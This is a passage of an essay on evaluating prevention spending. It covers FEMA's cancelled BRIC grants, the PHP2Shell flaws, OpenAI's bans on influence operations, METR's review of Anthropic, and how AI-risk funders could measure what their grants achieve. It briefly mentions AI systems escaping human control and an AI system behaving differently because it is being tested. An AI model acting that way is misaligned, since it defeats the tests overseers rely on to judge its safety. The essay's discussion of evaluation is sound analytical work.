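Officials and managers face similar incentives even without an election. FEMA staff told Healy and Malhotra that the agency turned toward relief partly because critics of its work after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on how poorly it helped victims, and few people had asked why so many buildings fell down.

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, examined why companies abandon useful process improvements. A manager who needs more output can have people work harder, which helps at once, or improve the process, which takes time away from production and helps later. Under pressure, managers have people work harder and cut maintenance and training to make time for it. The process then deteriorates, output falls short again, and managers apply more pressure,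 a cycle Repenning and Sterman call a capability trap.

A hypothetical example shows why the harm from cutting maintenance is hard to see from inside an organization. Suppose a team spends 30 hours a week on production and 10 on maintaining its machines. If the manager cancels the maintenance and the team spends those hours on production, output rises by a third immediately. If the machines then lose 2% of their productivity each month, output stays above its old level for 14 months. A manager promoted after a year would leave with a record of higher output, and the successor would have to deal with the breakdowns. Restoring the maintenance would cut output by another quarter before it did any good.

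Repenning and Sterman add that managers who see output fall tend to blame workers' effort, because they can see people working but not a process wearing out. An employee who stays all night to restart a machine is treated as a hero, while one whose machine never stopped goes unnoticed. Their evidence comes from company case studies, so it is more useful for explaining how the trap works than for estimating how common it is.

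Governments can also neglect prevention when nothing has gone wrong for a while. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government began improving the levees around New Orleans. It moved the completion date from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina arrived in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of the city's residents named levees and flood defenses among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named them as the top concern. The two questions differed slightly, but that can't explain much of such a large drop, and a short period without a flood was not a good reason for it.

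### Too little and too much

Fear of blame can also increase spending. An official who wants to keep their job has reason to compare the political harm of adopting a measure with the blame they would face for a disaster, multiplied by the disaster's probability. This resembles a break-even calculation with blame in place of damage. After an attack, officials can expect much more blame if a second one occurs, whether or not it has become more likely. The blame they fear then shrinks over a long quiet period, although the danger may not have changed.

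Prevention is therefore likely to get too little money when its benefits come after the official who funds it has left, when people regard the harm as an act of nature, and when the work is out of sight, as with levees and maintenance. Prevention is likely to get too much when an attack is fresh in people's minds, everyone can see the protection, and other people bear much of the burden, as passengers do in airport queues. The managers who repaired every minor computer before 2000 had a similar incentive to overspend.

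A government can neglect one kind of prevention while giving too much attention to another. Federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election, though it rose from $1.75 to $3.55 if firefighting grants are included. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to a shift in priorities toward terrorism. They suggest that airline security may have received too much attention in the same period because voters could see it.

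Fear after a disaster can lead to worthwhile spending as well as waste. Experts called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina. In 2006 California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, with 64% in favor. Even in Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not directly protect, 67% voted for the bonds. Evaluators still have to compare the cost with the expected loss to tell whether fear has corrected underspending or caused overspending.

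### The cancelled grant program

In 2018 Congress worked around weak political demand for prevention by tying its funding to relief spending. For each major disaster, the president may set aside an amount equal to 6% of certain relief spending for prevention work before the next one, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service paper. FEMA used this money to start Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) in 2020, and heavy relief spending on COVID-19 soon made the fund large. Communities applied for $15.7 billion over four years, and FEMA selected projects worth $4.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026).

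On April 4, 2025, FEMA announced that it was ending BRIC. It called the program "riddled with inefficiencies" and said it focused on climate change, according to Granted AI's *$11 Billion in FEMA Disaster Reimbursements Are Stuck in Limbo*.

The complaint about inefficiency had some basis. Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026) gives figures from a GAO review published that October. By March 2025 FEMA had awarded 1,245 grants worth about $2.5 billion, but had paid out only $62 million and closed 37 grants. The median time to review an application and award the money was seven to nine months. GAO recommended ways to speed this up.

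However, neither of FEMA's reasons concerned how much damage the projects would prevent. Slow paperwork is a fault in a program's outputs, and whether a flood wall's sponsors were thinking about climate change does not affect how much water it holds back.

Only 3% of BRIC's grants had closed, so the program had almost no track record. The evidence available in April 2025 came from older programs. The engineering estimate was about $6 saved per dollar, and county comparisons mostly found smaller savings, though still above the cost. This evidence supported keeping BRIC and fixing its delays, but it could not show that BRIC was choosing projects as good as the earlier ones.

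FEMA could still find out whether the program reduced losses. Communities had asked for more than three times the money available, so FEMA had to turn many projects down, and evaluators could compare later losses in communities that narrowly won funding with losses in those that narrowly missed it. The program's cancellation made it possible to also compare communities whose projects went ahead early with those whose projects had not. By March 2026, FEMA had committed money to 94% of the projects it selected in the program's first year but only 26% of those from its fourth. The communities whose projects went ahead early may have had more capable staff, which evaluators would need to allow for.

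Twenty states sued in July 2025. FEMA's acting head told the court that the agency had not ended BRIC, "contrary to publicity otherwise". In August, Judge Richard Stearns barred the government from spending BRIC's money on anything else while the case continued. On December 11 he ruled that the termination was unlawful and permanently prohibited it. According to Bureaucracy Times, he found that the termination violated both an appropriations law and the constitutional separation of powers. The ruling did not require FEMA to award any particular grant and left the agency free to replace BRIC with a different mitigation program.

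FEMA said it would comply but gave no timetable, so the states went back to court in February 2026. On March 6 Stearns gave the agency 21 days to invite new applications, and it did so on March 25, offering $1 billion. FEMA had awarded nothing under BRIC for about 11 months. *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) reports that communities had meanwhile begun to scale back projects they had planned for years. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) objected that the new round imposed conditions unrelated to disasters, such as a demand for résumés.

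Applications closed on July 23 (FEMA, 2026). By late 2026 the agency was approving BRIC money again. The approvals included $1.3 million for Puerto Rico, announced by September 1 (*FEMA approves more than $100 million for Puerto Rico recovery*, 2026), and projects in North Carolina in November (WWAY, *FEMA approves more than $187 Million for North Carolina toward hazard mitigation*, 2026).

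## AI risk grants: which of these methods carry over

FEMA's grants protect against floods, which happen often enough for evaluators to count the damage. Funders of work to reduce AI risks have a harder task. Some of the harms they worry about, such as hacking, happen every day, but others, such as AI systems escaping human control, might happen only once and leave no one able to evaluate the grants.

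### What the funders report

The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It calls these figures a proxy for how many promising opportunities it is finding. Dollar figures and grant counts are both outputs, and grant counts can mislead even about how much a funder gives. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a table that compares funders, lists 234 grants totaling $6 million from the funding platform Manifund in 2025, and 226 totaling about $400 million from Coefficient Giving (apparently on a broader definition than the $351 million).

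Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) judges the organization's health grants by an estimated outcome, over 100,000 lives saved, and its AI grants by how a field grew. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

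That 80% is an intermediate result, and its significance depends on how many of those people would have entered the field anyway. MATS could estimate this by comparing applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. It admits 4% to 7% of applicants, so a cohort of 100 implies roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applications, and many of the people it rejects must be nearly as good as those it accepts. If 50% of the narrowly rejected also entered the field, the program's effect would be about 30 percentage points instead of 80. Comparing 100 people from each group would measure that difference to within about 13 points.

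Coefficient Giving has also tried to evaluate its grants with surveys. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes two of them, from 2020 and 2023. Its author, Asya, works on the team that funds fellowships, courses and student groups, which gave away over $150 million in 2025. The team asked people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to do so, to name the four most important influences on their careers. In 2023, 60% named a program or organization that the team was funding. University groups were the most common answer, named by 25% of 329 people.

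The respondents listed these influences without prompting, which makes their answers more credible. But the survey covered people who had entered the field or seemed likely to. If 60% of similar people who chose other careers had been just as involved in the same programs, the programs might have made no difference. People can also sincerely name an influence that changed little. One colleague whom Asya quotes would probably have entered AI governance anyway, but a grant and a fellowship got them there much faster, which is worth less than adding a whole career to the field.

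The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to early projects, is closing. Its managers explain in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that its track record mostly reflects particular people's judgment, so a new team should not inherit the name. EA Funds, which ran it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million and averaging about $43,000. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has promised quarterly reports that will also assess impact.

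Government funders report outputs too. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports the number of projects and a total of £27 million. ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, applies a counterfactual test when it chooses programs, in that each should aim at something unlikely to happen without ARIA. It has also publicly changed the focus of its Safeguarded AI program. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes the new focus on broader mathematical tools and cybersecurity to the rapid advance of AI. Since the 2024 aims are still on record, an evaluator can ask whether ARIA learned something or just replaced a target it was going to miss.

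| Funder | What it reports | Type | What an evaluator would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million committed in 2025 | Output | What the money changed |
| UK AISI | 60 alignment projects | Output | Which results developers used |
| Long-Term Future Fund | More than 820 grants | Output | How many projects would have found other money |
| Coefficient Giving, quoting MATS | Over 80% of alumni in the field | Intermediate result | Careers of people MATS narrowly rejected |
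| Coefficient Giving | 60% of those surveyed name a funded program | Intermediate result | Answers from people who chose other careers |
| Coefficient Giving (health) | Over 100,000 lives saved | Estimated outcome | The trials behind the estimate |

None of the AI figures is an estimate of how much the risk fell. Evaluators also need to check who caused any intermediate results. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, reports that a group it funds built a data standard that CAISI, a US government center that evaluates AI, has adopted. But the $63,000 grant pays for a public dashboard, so the adoption is evidence that the group is competent and doesn't show what the grant achieved.

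The funders know more than they publish. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff cite private information about grantees and a decade of watching what their grants did or didn't achieve. This knowledge may well make them better at choosing grants, but outsiders can't check it, just as the public couldn't check the NSA's secret cases. The same remedy is available here, a review of the files by someone with no stake in the result.

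### A test that almost everything passes

Break-even analysis gave the border rule a demanding target, 13% of all terrorism risk. Applied to a catastrophe, the same method gives a target so low that it is almost useless. Suppose a $50 million program is meant to prevent a disaster that would kill 330 million people, about the population of the United States, and value each life at $10 million. The program breaks even if it cuts the probability of the disaster by

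$50 million / (330 million × $10 million) ≈ 0.000000015

or about 1.5 in 100 million. Even $1 billion of grants would need to cut it by only 3 in 10 million.

Almost any program could claim that much, and nobody could disprove it. The test also cannot rank programs. On these assumptions, a program that cuts the risk by 1 in 10 million is worth $330 million and one that cuts it by 1 in 10,000 is worth $330 billion, a thousand times as much, yet both pass easily.

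By the same calculation, a program that *raises* the risk by 1 in 10 million, perhaps by helping someone build dangerous systems sooner, does $330 million of harm. Asya accepts that efforts to build up the field can backfire, for instance by misrepresenting its ideas or empowering the wrong people, but expects the good to outweigh the harm. With stakes this large, whether a program reduces the risk at all matters more than whether it reduces it by enough.

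A funder can compare programs at equal cost. Fifty million dollars would pay for almost 1,200 grants of the Long-Term Future Fund's average size, or cover a little under a third of the $160 million that Coefficient Giving recently approved for Resolution, a new alignment research organization. The value of a life and the number of lives at stake affect both options equally, so the funder can leave them out of the comparison.

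The comparison then depends on the evidence behind each claimed reduction. Suppose one program pays testers who find 20 serious flaws a year in AI systems, and developers fix half of them. Another pays for research with an estimated 10% chance of producing a method that would fix 200. On these figures, the research has 20 expected fixes and the testing has 10. But the testing figures come from records, while the 10% is an estimate by a researcher who wants the grant. If the true chance is 3%, the research has only six expected fixes. A funder should check whether each number is a count, a comparison, a forecast by someone with a known record, or a guess.

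Such comparisons get weaker as the programs get less alike. Two programs that fix the same kind of flaw can be compared without estimating how much fixing it reduces risk, because that effect is the same for both. The estimate is needed when one program fixes flaws and the other advises legislators.

Adding up the claimed reductions in risk is a useful check. If each of 226 grants in a year were said to cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, the total would be 22.6 points, which is more than the whole risk on many estimates.

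### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Evaluators can do much better with harms that happen often. In 2024, researchers found several bugs in PHP, a programming language that runs on roughly 70% of websites. Nobody could exploit the bugs, so nobody fixed them. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that another team, with help from AI, later worked out how to use them to take over servers. PHP's maintainers released emergency patches for the two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, on October 21, 2026.

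Attackers tried to exploit PHP2Shell at once. The next day, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attempts. Japanese banks went offline. Five days after the patches, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no widespread exploitation and no known public report of a successful attack on a real organization.

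By then people could already argue, as they had after Y2K, about whether quick work had averted a disaster. Whittaker wrote that a wave of mass hacking had been "largely averted". But Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, had quoted experts who thought most of the publicly available attacks worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. If they were right, there would have been little mass hacking that week even without the patches. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted.

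This case had an untreated group. Security researchers run decoy servers, which look like ordinary machines but exist only to record attacks. One researcher left some decoys unpatched, and attackers took control 35 times. This shows part of the counterfactual, that attackers could exploit the flaws on an unpatched machine. It doesn't show how often attacks would have succeeded on ordinary servers, because the researcher deliberately chose a setup that made attacks easy.

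Another set of decoys suggests that success was rare. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts by October 28 and two successes, both from the same address. Many of the attempts may have been crude or aimed at decoys without the flaw, so these counts don't give a success rate for attacks on unpatched servers. The number of attempts also isn't a good estimate of what would have happened without the patches, because announcing a repair shows attackers where to look. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that the first attempts came on October 17, but mass activity began only after the patches came out.

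Researchers could have learned more by testing patched and unpatched decoys in both the easy setup and an ordinary one. If attackers had broken into many ordinary unpatched decoys and no patched ones, researchers could have credited the patches with protecting similar servers. If attackers had broken into almost none of either, the difficulty of the attack would have been a better explanation for the quiet week. Researchers can make a rougher version of the same comparison with real servers, because many still run outdated versions of PHP. Those servers' owners are probably careless in other ways too, which would partly explain a high rate of break-ins.

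The date on which an evaluator stops counting also matters. Two security companies, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos, reported successful attacks and then retracted the reports. On October 28, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) described 24 compromised firewalls and a breach that began with them. A week later, the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) said the attack was ravaging servers. The security firm Trail of Bits had also built an unreleased version that, according to its chief executive, worked on ordinary servers. Concluding on October 26 that the danger was exaggerated would have been premature.

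A decoy system can be hacked 35 times in a week, which gives evaluators plenty of events to count. They can't run a similar experiment for a catastrophe that nobody can observe and survive. For those risks, they have to rely on tests of individual safeguards and on indirect evidence such as near misses, technical milestones and conditional forecasts.

### Banned accounts and the four questions

AI companies also publish lists of threats they have stopped. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The four questions about the NSA's foiled plots also help in evaluating these lists.

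There was clearly something to stop. According to OpenAI, the Russian operators ran a front research center in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names.

It is less clear whether OpenAI stopped the campaigns. The articles had already been published, and some of the Russian claims had spread far enough to draw official denials. After a ban, the operators could switch to another company's model or download one. The Iranians' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention, so ending them probably prevented little harm.

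To credit OpenAI's monitoring, an evaluator would need to know whether the first lead came from that monitoring or from a journalist, a government or another company. The evaluator would also need to know whether someone else could have acted in time. An editor who had checked the seven journalists' identities might have stopped the articles without OpenAI's help. The number of banned accounts is an output, and a better measure would be how much the same operators published in the months before and after the ban.

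### What outside reviewers gain and lose

In November 2026 the evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which an outsider without access could hardly have established.

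Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the points that matter most. This is still much better than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR saw the evidence and was willing to contradict the company. A second reviewer with the same access could test METR's reasoning without publishing anything sensitive. Anthropic could also agree to release the evidence after a fixed time, when it would be less useful to competitors.

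METR measured a rate of progress, which doesn't show how much any safety program at Anthropic reduces risk. Access alone wouldn't show that either.

### A delay of two to three days

Some effects can be estimated only by modeling. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

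Two or three days is only 5% to 7% of the six weeks. A gap of this kind is plausible, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and other developers did not stop. But nobody can observe when dangerous capabilities would have arrived without the delay, and a difference of two or three days would be too small to detect even if that date were clear. The estimate's accuracy depends on the model's assumptions about what limits progress.

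The estimate can still be useful for comparison. If the same model gives a postponement of two days for one kind of pause and two months for another, the ranking may be right even if both numbers are too inaccurate to use. The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic did with the time. Six weeks of security work could be worth more than the postponement, or it could be worth nothing.

### Y2K as a model for AI

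Some AI safety writers see the Y2K repairs as a model because experts warned of a technical danger, institutions believed them, and the work was finished on time. In online discussions, they have asked why the repairs went so much better than the response to COVID-19. One answer is that an engineer could set a clock forward and show a manager the system crashing. Another is that each system needed one repair, which could be made at any time over several years, whereas the pandemic required everyone to change their behavior within weeks and keep it up.

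Sceptics of the Y2K preparations object that the counterfactual is unknown, because no unprepared organization suffered a disaster that would show what the others avoided. Defenders reply that later accidents show how failures spread. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. That accident is good evidence that one fault in widely used software can do great damage, but not that the Y2K faults were of that kind.

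The sceptics are right that Y2K can't prove that large precautions are worthwhile. The clock test offers a more useful lesson because it let people see a failure before it could hurt anyone. Tests of AI systems can do something similar for known kinds of failure. But the Y2K engineers knew the fault and the date, and an AI system might behave differently because it is being tested, which the Y2K programs could not do.

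### Four things a funder can arrange in advance

The first method takes little effort. Before a program starts, the funder writes down what each explanation predicts. Suppose a grant pays for a filter to stop people from using an AI model for hacking. If the filter works, successful misuse might fall from 100 cases a month to below 50. If it does nothing, the count should stay near 100. If there was never much of a threat, testers should find only a handful of cases even before the filter starts. Once these predictions are recorded, nobody can later interpret every result as a success. The method fails when all the explanations predict the same thing. "No catastrophe by 2030" is likely whether most programs work or not, so recording that prediction adds almost nothing.

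Funders can also ask developers to introduce safeguards in stages. The security company Wordfence did this in 2026, though not as an experiment. After a serious flaw in the website software WordPress became public on July 17, paying customers received firewall protection the same day and users of the free version received it on August 16, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). Comparing break-ins between the two groups over those 30 days would give a rough measure of the firewall's effect. The comparison would probably overstate that effect, because people who pay for security are also likely to install patches sooner. Choosing at random who gets protection first would remove this bias.

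Large trials are much more feasible here than in counterterrorism. A program that mentors potential extremists can't realistically recruit 47,000 people for each group, but a company with hundreds of thousands of users can run a trial that size. A staged rollout becomes misleading when attackers can move between the groups. A hacker blocked on one account may open another that the filter doesn't cover yet, and the comparison would then count a displaced attack as a prevented one.

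Where the harm is small, a developer can keep an untreated comparison group for longer, for example by leaving an old spam filter on a random 1% of accounts. Decoys are better because nobody gets hurt when they fail. Neither approach is acceptable for real users if a single failure could kill people. No responsible developer would switch off a safeguard against helping with biological weapons for a random 1% of users, but the developer can still test it in a closed setting.

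Finally, funders can pay for independent tests. ARIA's 2026 funding call included a track for adversarial evaluation, in which teams try to break what others have built. If 300 well-designed attacks on a safeguard all fail, the upper limit on its failure rate for attacks of that kind is about 1%, by the rule of three. Like tests at airport checkpoints, these tests can't show whether untried methods would work or how many attackers there are. Testers whose next contract depends on the developer also have a reason to test less aggressively, so the funder should choose and pay them.

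### The case against demanding proof first

Many funders think it would be a mistake to require good evidence before giving money. MATS, for example, could not have provided such evidence in 2019, when it was a student side project. EA Funds expects most early grants to achieve little or nothing and a few great successes to make up for the rest. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* also accepts that many attempts will fail, and argues that a well-understood failure is often the most direct route to progress.

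A three-year trial might also deliver its results too late to matter. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. A demand for proof would also favor whatever is easiest to measure, as waiting times were at airports, over research whose benefits are uncertain but might be much larger.

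These are good arguments against requiring proof, especially for small first grants, but much weaker arguments against keeping records. A funder can write down its predictions in an afternoon and follow up with rejected applicants by survey. The argument for a $250,000 bet also doesn't extend to a $160 million one, where a mistake costs 640 times as much and the funder could easily afford independent tests. Spending 1% of a budget on evaluation is worthwhile if it makes the other 99% just over 1% more effective.

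Records matter more when a fund bets on rare successes, because a list of winners doesn't show whether the fund was skilled or lucky. Suppose a fund choosing carelessly among applicants would back a great success 1% of the time. Over 820 grants, it would still have about eight. A fund with 16 would have good evidence of skill, since careless choice would produce at least that many only about 1% of the time. But this works only if the fund decides beforehand what counts as a great success and roughly how many to expect. The Transformative AI Fund has promised its first quarterly report before the end of 2026 and could include those expectations in it.
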